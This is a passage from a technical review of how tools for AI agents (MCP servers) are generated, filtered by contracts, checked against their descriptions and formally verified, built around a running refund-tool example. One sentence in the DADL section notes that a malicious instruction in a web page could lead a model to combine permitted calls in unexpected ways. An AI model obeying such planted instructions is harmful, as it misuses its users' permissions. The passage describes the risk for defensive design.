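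Long tool lists also use many tokens and can slow the model down. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the schemas of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens with some models, and one model needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the call. As schemas filled more of the context, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

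*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy, which it attributes to near-duplicates such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. Tools generated from an API also tend to include near-duplicates, such as separate operations for listing orders, searching them and fetching one.

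AutoMCP reduces the number of tools in two steps. It first removes operations that belong only to categories developers usually leave out: authentication, authorization, settings, user management, and deprecated or destructive operations. It then merges pairs such as `GET /orders` and `GET /orders/{id}` into one tool with an optional identifier. Filtering cut the total from 8,890 tools to 7,254, and merging cut it to 6,768. The median number of tools per API fell from 73 to 49.

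The filter would keep the refund tool because it treats only DELETE requests as destructive, and a refund uses POST. GitHub would still have 789 tools. The researchers tried 232 operations through merged tools, and all of them behaved as before. They did not test whether models choose better from the reduced sets.

Another approach is to keep every tool but show the model only a few for each request. ACE ranks tools by how similar their descriptions are to the request. With enriched text, its ten highest-ranked tools included the right Kubernetes tool 91.5% of the time. Granite-8B then chose correctly for 66% of requests, compared with 65.3% when it saw all 86 tools. If it always failed when the right tool was missing, it chose correctly in 0.66 / 0.915 = 72% of the cases where that tool was listed. The shorter list made choosing easier, but most of the gain was lost because the list omitted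 the right tool for 8.5% of requests.

This evidence counts against putting every generated tool into the prompt. It is weaker evidence against translating each API operation into one tool, which developers also do for about 90% of their tools after choosing a small part of the API. Liu and colleagues found that merging many tools into one can also hurt performance. A sensible default is therefore to generate one tool per operation and limit how many are in the prompt at once. None of these studies ran the same agent on both a complete generated server and a developer's selection from it, so the size of the benefit from limiting the tools is unknown.

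### One file per API instead of generated code

Someone also has to run and update a generated server. If the API changes, regenerating the server overwrites any custom code. *DeltaMCP* (2026) describes a tool that compares the old and new OpenAPI files and updates the existing server while keeping its custom code.

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) proposes a format for describing an API in a single text file, instead of generating server code for it. One shared program reads all the files and sends the requests. The entry for a refund would contain the method, path, arguments and an access label, which can be `read`, `write`, `admin`, `dangerous` or a custom value. The file's author can add hints that OpenAPI has no field for, such as "look up the order first".

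DADL's labels have to come from the author, because the HTTP method doesn't reliably indicate whether a call is dangerous. Dunkel cites `POST /search`, which only reads, and `GET /admin/reset-cache`, which is dangerous. AutoMCP's filter would not flag the second as destructive based on its method. DADL's labels don't enforce anything by themselves, and a wrong label can let a dangerous call through.

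The main advantage for a reviewer is that the file lists every address its tools can reach. Ordinary server code can construct addresses while it runs, so a reviewer may not find them all by reading it. The file limits where requests go but not what they contain. Even if a reviewer confirms that the refund tool reaches only the refund address, the tool can still request a refund of 45 when only 30 is left to refund.

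DADL also changes how the model finds tools by showing it only two, `search` and `execute`. The model searches for the operations it needs, then writes a short JavaScript program that calls them. According to Dunkel, listing all 1,833 tools in the public DADL collection would take about 142,000 tokens, while these two take about 1,000. This comparison omits the tokens used by searches, and the saving depends heavily on the length of the schemas, which average about 77 tokens per tool in Dunkel's figure and nearly 1,400 in the cloud study's.

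A person or program that approves calls now has to inspect code, and a malicious instruction in a web page could lead the model to combine permitted calls in unexpected ways. The shared program still checks each call inside the code against the user's permissions. Dunkel reports no comparison of how well agents complete tasks with DADL and with ordinary MCP servers. Dunkel produced most of the collection by giving a language model each API's documentation and correcting its drafts, so the format does not remove the guessing.

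### Models that write the tool itself

Besides describing and connecting to an existing service, a language model can write a new tool together with its description. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) introduced LATM, an early system of this kind. A strong model, such as GPT-4, reads three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function for it. If the function doesn't run, the model corrects it. The model then writes unit tests and, once they pass, adds examples of turning a question into a function call. A cheaper model can then use the function.

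LATM's six tasks included scheduling meetings and tracking objects. Cheaper models using the finished tools did about as well as larger ones, according to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024). The functions could use only Python's built-in libraries (*Advanced Tool Learning and Selection System (ATLASS)*, 2025), which suits puzzles better than company services. The unit tests are also a weak check, because the same model writes both the function and the tests, and it rewrites the calls in any test that fails.

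Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) add in *ToolSmith* that such tests run the function directly and so never check whether an agent can understand its description. Their system gives an agent the new tool and a request in ordinary language, with real values fetched from the service. For a refund, it would find an existing order, ask the agent to refund part of it, then query the order to see whether the total changed. If the result is wrong, the system reports the error and rewrites the tool. The paper reports no success rates.

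*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest by generating the service as well, because it needs many simulated services to train a model to use tools. It adapts an earlier system, EnvScaler, and generates each service in stages, starting with the kinds of records and the rules, then the list of operations, and finally the code. Together these form a contract for the service that specifies what each operation should do to the records.

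An executor then runs the operations on sample records, both those that read data and those that change it. An auditor compares the arguments, answers, errors and resulting records with the contract. If a refund tool in such a service accepted 45 when the rules allowed 30, the auditor should report it, and the system would revise the code, the schema or the contract and run the audit again. Like any testing, this can miss faults in cases the executor doesn't try.

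The researchers built 191 audited services this way, in areas from healthcare to insurance. They generated tasks for these services, each with small programs that check the outcome. For a refund of 25, one program might check that the refunded total rose from 50 to 75. The system rejects any goal that is already met at the start, so a model can't succeed by doing nothing.

Training on successful solutions to tasks that each used a single generated service raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 52.4 to 82.0 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The same training raised its score only from 16.9 to 29.2 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with real MCP servers. Training on tasks that combined several generated services gave a much higher MCP-Atlas score of 47.2. The final model was trained on all the data, including tasks from services that other people had built, and then on pairs of better and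 worse decisions. It scored 88.2 on τ²-bench and 56.2 on MCP-Atlas.

The generated tools are therefore useful for practice. The scores can't show how much the audit contributed, because every generated service had passed it. The auditor also has no real shop to compare the contract with. If the generated contract did not limit refunds to the amount paid, the audit would pass a tool that followed the contract but refunded too much.

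## Inferring a tool's preconditions and effects

Davinci-Tool could write contracts for its services because it had also invented the services. The contract for an existing tool has to be inferred, and the tool's schema is little help. For example, the limit on `refund_order` depends on the shop's records, and the effect of a refund can be seen only by comparing those records before and after the call. To infer a contract, a program therefore needs documentation, source code or traces (logs of earlier calls).

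### Using contracts to choose which tools to show

A system that has contracts for many tools can use them to shorten the list that the model sees. Ranking tools by similarity to the request, as ACE does, can favor tools that the agent can't use yet. For example, a request to answer an email matches the tool for sending a message, even if the agent hasn't found the email yet. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) proposes causal minimal tool filtering, which selects tools by their preconditions and effects instead.

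Their contracts are much simpler than the refund contract. Each lists the pieces of information a tool requires and the pieces it produces, along with a risk label and an optional cost. Let s be the set of pieces available so far, R the set the tool requires and E the set it produces. The tool can run if R ⊆ s, and afterwards the available set is s ∪ E. This resembles STRIPS without the delete list, so the contracts can't represent information going out of date.

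The filter also needs the goal, written as another set. It searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from s to the goal, and it shows the model only the first tool in that sequence. For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", it works like this:

1. The available information is `date`, `event_description` and `new_time`, and the goal is `event_updated`.
2. The tool `update_event` would reach the goal, but it requires an `event_id`. The tool `search_events` produces one, so the filter shows only `search_events`.
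3. After the search, `event_id` is available, and the filter shows only `update_event`.

The model never sees `create_event` or `delete_event`, although both have to do with calendars.

Four models completed 99% of 102 calendar, email and file tasks when hand-written contracts filtered which of 100 invented tools they saw, compared with 83% when they saw every tool. The high score is mostly due to the filter, because when it leaves only one tool visible, the model only has to fill in the arguments. Each task had a single intended sequence of tools, so a model that used another valid sequence could fail.

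A refund contract in this format would require `order_id` and `amount` and produce something like `refund_issued`. It could prevent the agent from issuing a refund before finding the order, but it could not distinguish a refund of 25 from one of 45, because an amount is available in both cases.

### How Contract2Tool infers a contract

Writing such contracts by hand is slow when there are hundreds of tools, and they have to be updated whenever the tools change. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, June 2026) tested whether a language model could infer the contracts instead.

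1. The system collects evidence about a tool. Babu and Iyer compared six versions of this evidence: the name alone; the name and description; these plus the schema; all of these plus short documentation; traces; and documentation with traces.
2. A model reads the evidence and fills in what the tool requires, what it produces, its risk and, optionally, its cost.
3. Software translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`. It removes duplicates and rejects terms outside the vocabulary, because the filter compares names exactly.
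4. The filter uses the finished contracts to decide which tool the agent sees.

A trace records the information available before a call, the tool, its arguments, whether the call succeeded, the output, and the information available afterwards. Any new information available after a successful call is an effect. A failed call may indicate a missing precondition, but the experiments used mostly successful calls.

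Babu and Iyer first compared the inferred contracts with the hand-written ones for the same 100 tools. The scores below for preconditions and effects are F1 scores, which combine the share of inferred items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. All figures are averages over several models.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Risk label correct | Whole contract correct |
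|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| With schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| With schema and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The schema is almost enough to determine the preconditions, probably because a precondition in this format is close to a list of required arguments. But the inferred effects became less accurate as the models were given more input. The risk label was wrong about a third of the time, which would matter if a team used it to decide which calls need human approval.

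### The calendar-search error

The calendar search shows how documentation can mislead. Several models inferred that it produces a list of events, which is a sensible description for a human reader. But `update_event` requires an `event_id`, and this contract doesn't list one among the search's outputs, so the filter finds no path from the search to the update.

Babu and Iyer checked which tool the filter showed at each of the 283 steps in the intended solutions. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong tool in 8.1%. With contracts inferred from traces, it showed the right tool at every step. In the traces, `event_id` appears after each successful search, so the model could correct the effect.

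The search does return a list, and the entries have identifiers, but which description is useful depends on what the next tool requires. This makes it hard to judge such a contract by looking at one tool. The best contracts, which came from documentation and traces together, exactly matched the hand-written ones for only 77% of tools, yet the filter made no mistakes with them because no task depended on the differences.

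Four models then attempted the 102 tasks:

| Tools shown at each step | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| Five chosen by keyword | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| Every tool whose requirements are met | 0.620 | 4,648 |
| One, chosen with hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| One, chosen with inferred contracts | 0.980 | 2,528 |

The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 0.96 to 0.92. It is too small to mean much. With every tool shown, success was 0.83 in the earlier paper and 0.775 in this one, on the same number of tasks and with nearly the same models.

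The perfect score for traces is a best case. The tools were simulations that returned prepared outputs, so there were no outages, permission errors or unexpected side effects. The traces used the fixed vocabulary, which already contained `event_id`, so comparing the information before and after a search showed directly what the search had added. In a log from a real calendar, the response would have many fields, and someone would have to work out which of them the next tool needs. The traces also came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, whereas real logs may lack rare but important calls. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review inferred contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

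### What successful refunds leave open

Preconditions that compare numbers are harder to learn, even from a log that includes the shop's records. Suppose the log covers three orders, each with 80 paid and 50 already refunded, so that 30 is left. Agents requested refunds of 10, 25 and 30, and all three succeeded. These traces fit the real limit, amount ≤ paid − refunded. They also fit amount ≤ 30 and amount ≤ paid. More successful refunds on orders like these would not help, because the three conditions allow all of them. A useful trace is one about which the conditions disagree:

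| New trace, on an order with 80 paid | amount ≤ 30 | amount ≤ paid − refunded | amount ≤ paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 succeeds with 60 left | ruled out | fits | fits |
| 45 refused with 30 left | fits | fits | ruled out |
| 25 refused with 20 left | ruled out | fits | ruled out |

A successful call can rule out a condition that is too strict, but only a refusal can rule out one that is too lenient, so a log of only successes is always compatible with a tool that has no limit. The refusal in the last row rules out both wrong conditions if the amount caused it. An expired login would also produce a refusal, so the log has to include the error message. If every order in the log cost 80, the condition amount ≤ 80 − refunded would still fit the log.

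A developer who wants such traces has to request refunds that the shop should refuse. Doing this on a test copy is safer, because a live server without the limit would pay them.

Programs that learn from traces can also overfit to them. Daikon, a tool much older than language models, infers conditions that were true every time a program ran. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) ran Daikon on Java methods, including one that computes absolute values. A typical result was that if the input is one of three observed numbers, the output is one of three observed numbers. The equivalent for the refund log would be that the amount is 10, 25 or 30.

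### Inferring specifications from source code

A system that has the source code can check a proposed contract against the program itself, not only against logged calls. Two similarly named systems from 2026, SpecAgent for C and Spec-Agent for C++, do this for ordinary software.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, rely on Frama-C, a program that tries to prove that C code satisfies a written specification. Several agents share the work, and none of them may change the code:

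1. A planning agent decides which functions and loops need specifications, and in what order.
2. A generation agent writes them, using up to three similar examples from a tutorial.
3. Frama-C tries to prove them. If a proof fails, a repair agent looks for the cause, which may lie in the specification of a different function.
4. Once the proofs succeed, a critique agent looks for specifications that are true but weak, and can send them back for improvement.

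The repair agent may have to change the contract of a called function, as the refund code shows. Suppose `refund_order` calls a function `remaining`, whose contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. Frama-C then can't prove that the refunded total stays within the amount paid. The agent has to strengthen the contract of `remaining` to result = paid − refunded, because rewriting the contract of `refund_order` won't fix this.

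For the critique, Ma and colleagues call a function twice with identical inputs and ask Frama-C to prove, from the contract alone, that both results are equal. Suppose the refund function returns the new refunded total, and a customer who paid 80 and has already been refunded 50 requests another 25. The postcondition `result ≤ paid` allows both 75 and 80, so the proof fails. The postcondition `result = refunded + amount` allows only 75, so the proof succeeds. The test covers only returned values, so it would miss a contract that lets the function erase the customer's address.

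On 50 programs from 14 public code collections, 96.8% of SpecAgent's specifications were correct, and they covered 89.0% of the reference specifications. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.6, 96.1% were correct and coverage was 82.4%. Without the critique stage, SpecAgent's coverage fell to 82.1%. Ma and colleagues also tried to prove 811 given properties of other programs, such as the absence of certain crashes. SpecAgent's specifications were strong enough to prove 604 of them, and Codex's 523. On average, each program took 28 minutes and cost $0.62.

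C++ has no well-established verifier of this kind, so *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) uses fuzzing instead. Fuzzing runs a function on many automatically varied inputs. The paper's Spec-Agent first picks a logic to suit the function. Propositional logic is enough for simple conditions. A function with a loop may need first-order logic, which can express "for every item in the list". Code that allocates memory needs separation logic, which can state that two structures don't share any memory, and some functions need both. A model then writes a contract, and the system turns it into a check that runs alongside the function. If an input violates the contract, the model receives that input as a counterexample and tries again.

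The researchers tested Spec-Agent on two large libraries, BDE with 651 functions and BlazingMQ with 508. With its best model, it produced contracts that passed every test for 85.9% of BDE's functions and 77.7% of BlazingMQ's, compared with 81.5% and 66.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Excluding contracts that guarantee nothing lowers Spec-Agent's figures to about 81% and 65%, and Claude Code's to about 67% and 59%. Fuzzing was most useful for BlazingMQ, where it rejected 8% of the contracts that had passed the library's own tests. Two experts reviewed 100 contracts from each library and found no false ones.

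Both systems suit a company that owns its tools' code. Either could detect the `if` line in `refund_order` that the schema generators ignored. An outsider who sees only an MCP server has no code to check a contract against.

### Specifications that are true but too weak

A verifier accepts any specification that the code satisfies, including one that allows every result. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 Java method specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition.

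They scored each specification on correct outputs and on deliberately altered ones. For a refund that raises the total from 50 to 75, the altered outputs might be 74, 76 and 0. A good postcondition accepts 75 and rejects the others, while refunded′ ≤ paid accepts all four. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. This is a rough figure, since two human raters agreed with the classification for only 67 of 100 specifications.

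One contract from Spec-Agent, for a function that writes formatted text into memory, is an example of a weak specification. The postcondition allows the function to return −1, the value for failure, on any input. If the function returns anything else, the contract requires only that the memory cells contain some value, without relating that value to the text.

Preconditions can also be useless because they exclude too much. The older tool Houdini starts with a large set of template conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. If a refund contract required the amount to be both above and below zero, any code would satisfy it, because no call could meet the precondition. A monitor that enforced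 the contract would refuse every refund. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94% of the methods, the highest rate of any approach, but only 2% received an adequate postcondition.

Agents can use these scores to write better postconditions. When Codex could see the scores while writing, the share of methods with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on the same benchmark, measured on tests it had not seen.

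### Specifications that record a bug

Suppose the programmer at the shop mistakenly compared the amount with `order.paid` instead of `order.paid - order.refunded`. An order with 80 paid and 50 refunded would then accept another refund of 45. A model that reads this code may infer the precondition amount ≤ paid. The verifier would prove that the code conforms to this contract, fuzzing would find no counterexample, and the log might contain successful refunds of 45. None of these checks can reveal the mistake, because they all compare the contract with what the code does.

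A possible remedy is to also give the model the written requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which give wrong answers. Three models received the problem statement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for Frama-C to check the program against. If the specification follows the requirement, the proof should fail when the program is wrong.

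Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received such a specification. Most of the other specifications were invalid, inaccurate or impossible to classify. In 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%), Frama-C accepted the wrong program. The specification had copied the program's error in 111 of these cases and was too weak to expose it in the other 74. These counts are approximate because software classified the specifications by running test cases, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers only moderately well.

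Frama-C accepted only 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs (18%), compared with 7% on wrong ones. If a team checked equal numbers of correct and wrong programs this way, more than a quarter of the accepted programs would be wrong (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18)). The models ran with their reasoning modes off and might do better with them on.

The same tendency appeared in earlier work on software tests. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was less accurate at recognizing correct test assertions when the code it was given had a bug, and its explanations for wrong answers cited what the code did.

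Hiding the code from the model prevents it from copying the code's errors. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models saw only a function's signature and documentation, and one resulting contract exposed a mismatch between the documentation and the code in a published dataset. But contracts written this way are harder to prove. Wang and colleagues found that, for correct programs, Frama-C could verify 23% of specifications written from the code alone but only 9% of those written from the requirement and signature. Models may also invent conditions. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 failed sets of postconditions and attributed 34% of the failures to claims that neither the code nor the documentation supported.

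Even so, generated postconditions can find real bugs. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), they caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from large Java projects, including some that Daikon missed. For the faulty refund tool, a model that sees only the documentation might reasonably guess that a refund can't exceed the amount left on the order. Requesting 45 on a test order with 30 left would then reveal that the code conflicts with the guess, and someone at the shop would have to decide which is wrong.

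## Whether a tool does what its description says

The faulty refund tool in the previous section allowed a refund of 45 when only 30 was left. This is a conformance failure because the tool's code does not match its contract. An agent that complies with every published limit can still cause harm if the tool does something other than what its contract says.

A model choosing among tools usually has only their names, schemas and descriptions, without the source code that a programmer could often check, so a wrong description can lead directly to a wrong call.

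### A formal definition of inconsistency

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, gave a formal definition in June. They treat a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is everything the model can see, including the name and schema, and C is the code. The functionality Φ is what the tool does for its caller, and Ψ is the set of its effects on the surroundings. Each has a claimed version, which D states or implies, and an actual version, which C produces. The tool is inconsistent if

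Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Functionality has to match the description exactly, so a missing or extra feature is a mismatch. Effects mismatch only if the tool has one that the description doesn't declare. If a description lists writing a log file as a possible effect and the tool never writes one, the effects are still consistent. For `refund_order`, the declared effect is a higher refunded total. If the code also erased the customer's address, that change would be in Ψ_act but not in Ψ_claim.

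Shi and colleagues distinguish seven subtypes. These examples are theirs, and the exchange-rate tool is a real one:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | search local files by name | also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | search local and cloud files by name | searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | get a local weather forecast | looks up exchange rates |
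| Ambiguous functionality | process local files | searches them by name |
| Undeclared resource use | search local files by name | first indexes the whole disk |
| Undeclared change of state | get the weather for a city | saves the city in the user's history |
| Undeclared data flow | search local files by name | uploads the search term |

The definition handles ambiguity poorly, because a vague description gives no definite Φ_claim to compare with the code. Many ordinary descriptions have a milder form of this problem. Most readers would take "Refund all or part of an order" to mean that refunds can't exceed the price. The faulty refund tool would then be inconsistent, since it would refund 95 on an order of 80. But the description doesn't state a limit, and another reader might call it incomplete instead. Someone still has to interpret the English to determine Φ_claim, even though the formula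 is exact.

### How DCIChecker compares text and code

Shi and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker, that uses a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) for this interpretation:

1. It scans a server's Python code for the usual ways of registering a tool, such as the `@mcp.tool()` marker, and extracts the name, schema and description.
2. Starting from the tool's main function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code. It skips general-purpose libraries but lists sensitive operations separately, such as network requests and reading secret keys.
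3. It asks the model whether the description and the code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent. The model answers each prompt with "consistent" or a subtype, and gives reasons.
4. If the two labels are identical, DCIChecker accepts the label. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

The second step matters if, for example, `refund_order` enforces the limit in a helper function, because a detector that read only the main function would miss it.

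DCIChecker asks a model opposite questions because the model's answer depends on the question's phrasing. The researchers measured this on 400 tools they had labelled themselves. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flags.

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
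| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The model missed more than half of the inconsistencies when asked only whether the text and code were consistent, and raised many false alarms when asked only whether they were inconsistent. The two labels differed for 153 of the 400 tools, and arbitration decided those cases.

DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions. In a set of artificial inconsistencies, it detected 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions and at least 38 of the 40 cases in every other subtype.

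### How often descriptions and code disagree

The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Among the 17,030 tools with a usable description, it flagged 11.2%. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

The true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher. The 400 labelled tools consisted of 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, whereas in the full collection, unflagged tools are about eight times as common. The researchers found 5 inconsistencies among the 200 unflagged tools, or 2.5%. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 378 of the 15,123 unflagged tools in the collection. With 96% precision, about 1,831 of the flagged ones are correct. Recall over the whole collection would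 then be

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%,

and about 13% of the described tools would be inconsistent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases, but 83% is a better guide than 97.5% for a company that wants to scan a whole catalogue.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35% of the cases, and undeclared effects made up about a quarter. According to its description, one tool requires the user to approve each order at a prompt before it goes to a financial exchange, but the code submits the order immediately. Another is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. Such mismatches can arise without bad intent, since a developer may describe a planned feature and never build it, or change the code and forget to update the description.

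DCIChecker can't follow a call beyond the server's own code. Mastouri and colleagues found that most official servers using the vendor's API simply pass the arguments on to it. For these servers' tools, DCIChecker can compare the description with the request the server sends, but not with what the vendor does in response.

### Descriptions that leave things out

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, report a much higher rate of defects. They examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. They counted missing or unclear information as a defect, even if the description didn't contradict the code. A language model scored each description on six components, using a rubric compiled from published advice. Fifty-six percent of the descriptions did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Other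 common defects were unstated limitations, unexplained arguments and missing advice on when to use the tool. By this standard, "Refund all or part of an order" is defective even if the code is correct, because it doesn't mention the refund limit.

*From Docs to Descriptions*, which covers 10,831 servers, reports 3,449 cases in which the stated meaning of an argument contradicted the schema or the code.

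An omission in a tool's description can make a model download far more data than it needs without causing an error. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a stock-price tool whose description calls for either a `period` or "start and end" but doesn't define arguments for the start and end dates. When asked about one month, a model uses `period` and downloads several years of prices. With another version of the tool, which has `start_date` and `end_date` arguments and states the date format, the model requests only the month it needs.

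The researchers then had a language model fill in the missing components and tested agents with the new descriptions. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one in six cases. Removing the examples from the new descriptions did no measurable harm. Added text may describe behavior that the code doesn't have, so rewritten descriptions need checking against the code as well as the old descriptions.

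### Testing the documentation

DCIChecker reads code without running it. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) introduced ToolFuzz as the first automated method for testing tool documentation. It generates requests that a user might make and looks for those that lead to a call that makes the tool crash or return an error, and those that the agent answers incorrectly.

The refund tool could fail in both ways. If a customer asks for a refund on "order 17" and the description omits that order numbers begin with a letter, the agent may send `17` and get an error. A mix-up of dollars and cents produces a wrong refund but no error. This second failure is harder to detect automatically because the test must include the correct refund amount for comparison.

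Milev and colleagues used ToolFuzz to test 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools of their own. ToolFuzz found 20 times as many failing inputs as two simpler methods that only prompted a model for test cases. Many of the LangChain tools had incomplete documentation.

Bug reports are another source of evidence, though only about failures that somebody noticed. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) started with 13,555 code repositories containing an MCP server and kept 279 after excluding unpopular and unsuitable ones. These had 3,282 usable bug reports, of which 407 concerned MCP itself. The rest were about ordinary software bugs, which could also make a tool differ from its description. The researchers sorted the 407 into five categories of fault, and surveyed developers confirmed that all five occur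 in practice. A tool that secretly uploads search terms is unlikely to appear in bug reports, because its users would get the results they expected.

### Proving the refund tool's postcondition

These methods can find mismatches but can't rule them out. A program verifier such as Frama-C can rule them out if the developer has the code and a written contract. Many verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that none exist.

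Suppose the core of the refund tool is:

```
if amount <= 0 or amount > paid - refunded:
    refuse
else:
    refunded := refunded + amount
```

The developer wants to prove that the refunded total never exceeds the amount paid, whatever the model requests. Let p be the amount paid, r the total refunded before the call, and a the requested amount.

1. The verifier assumes that r ≤ p when the call begins. A refusal changes nothing, so only the paying branch needs a proof.
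2. If the code pays, the amount must have passed the test, so a > 0 and a ≤ p − r. The new total is r + a. The proof obligation is that r ≤ p, a > 0 and a ≤ p − r together imply r + a ≤ p.
3. The verifier asks the solver for a counterexample, meaning values with r ≤ p, a > 0, a ≤ p − r and r + a > p. Adding r to both sides of a ≤ p − r gives r + a ≤ p, which contradicts the last condition. No counterexample exists, so the obligation is true for every order and every amount.

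The contract also requires the total to rise by exactly a, which follows from the assignment. Everything else must stay the same, so the verifier checks that the code changes no other record.

The faulty version checks a ≤ p instead of a ≤ p − r. The solver then finds a counterexample such as p = 80, r = 50 and a = 45, where the new total is 95.

The proof treats amounts as exact numbers, but the Python version of the tool declares `amount` as a `float`, a type that rounds most decimal fractions. If a customer paid 0.30 and has been refunded 0.10, Python calculates the remainder as 0.19999999999999998, so the tool rejects a refund of 0.20 that the contract allows. The verifier has to model the rounding to catch this error, and counting in whole cents avoids it.

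If the tool calculates `refunded` by adding up earlier refunds in a loop, the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true before and after every pass. In this case, the invariant is that the running sum equals the total of the refunds read so far. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its post *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that users often have to supply such conditions and that most developers have never learned how. It also notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Language models can now write many of these conditions and proofs.

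A written contract is useful even without a machine-checked proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found 8 from the source code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that the code was meant to follow. An ordinary contract would probably help less, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which also narrowed the search.

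### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

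The specifications came from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to the library. The project turned the expected outcome of these tests into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property for each of the 239 entry points is:

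*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.*

Writing outside the memory set aside for some data is an example of a memory-safety error. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. Fuzzing can't establish that no input causes a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 38 billion years.

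The proofs are about a mathematical model of the computer. In this model, each program is single-threaded and self-contained, and runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and simulated Linux behaviour. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified each proof, so readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, though they do have to trust that the statement and the model are right.

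Claude also found and patched bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. When Claude patched a library before proving the property, the proof applies to the patched version. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not verify, so the 123 libraries do not include every program attempted.

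The property doesn't establish that a library's output is correct. A refund tool that paid out 95 on an order of 80 would satisfy it, as long as the program exited normally. If the developer added the assertion `refunded <= paid` after each refund, the same kind of proof would also cover the refund limit, because it would have to show that the assertion never fails. The project didn't have to write specifications from scratch because it had fuzz tests. Most business rules have no such tests, and as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

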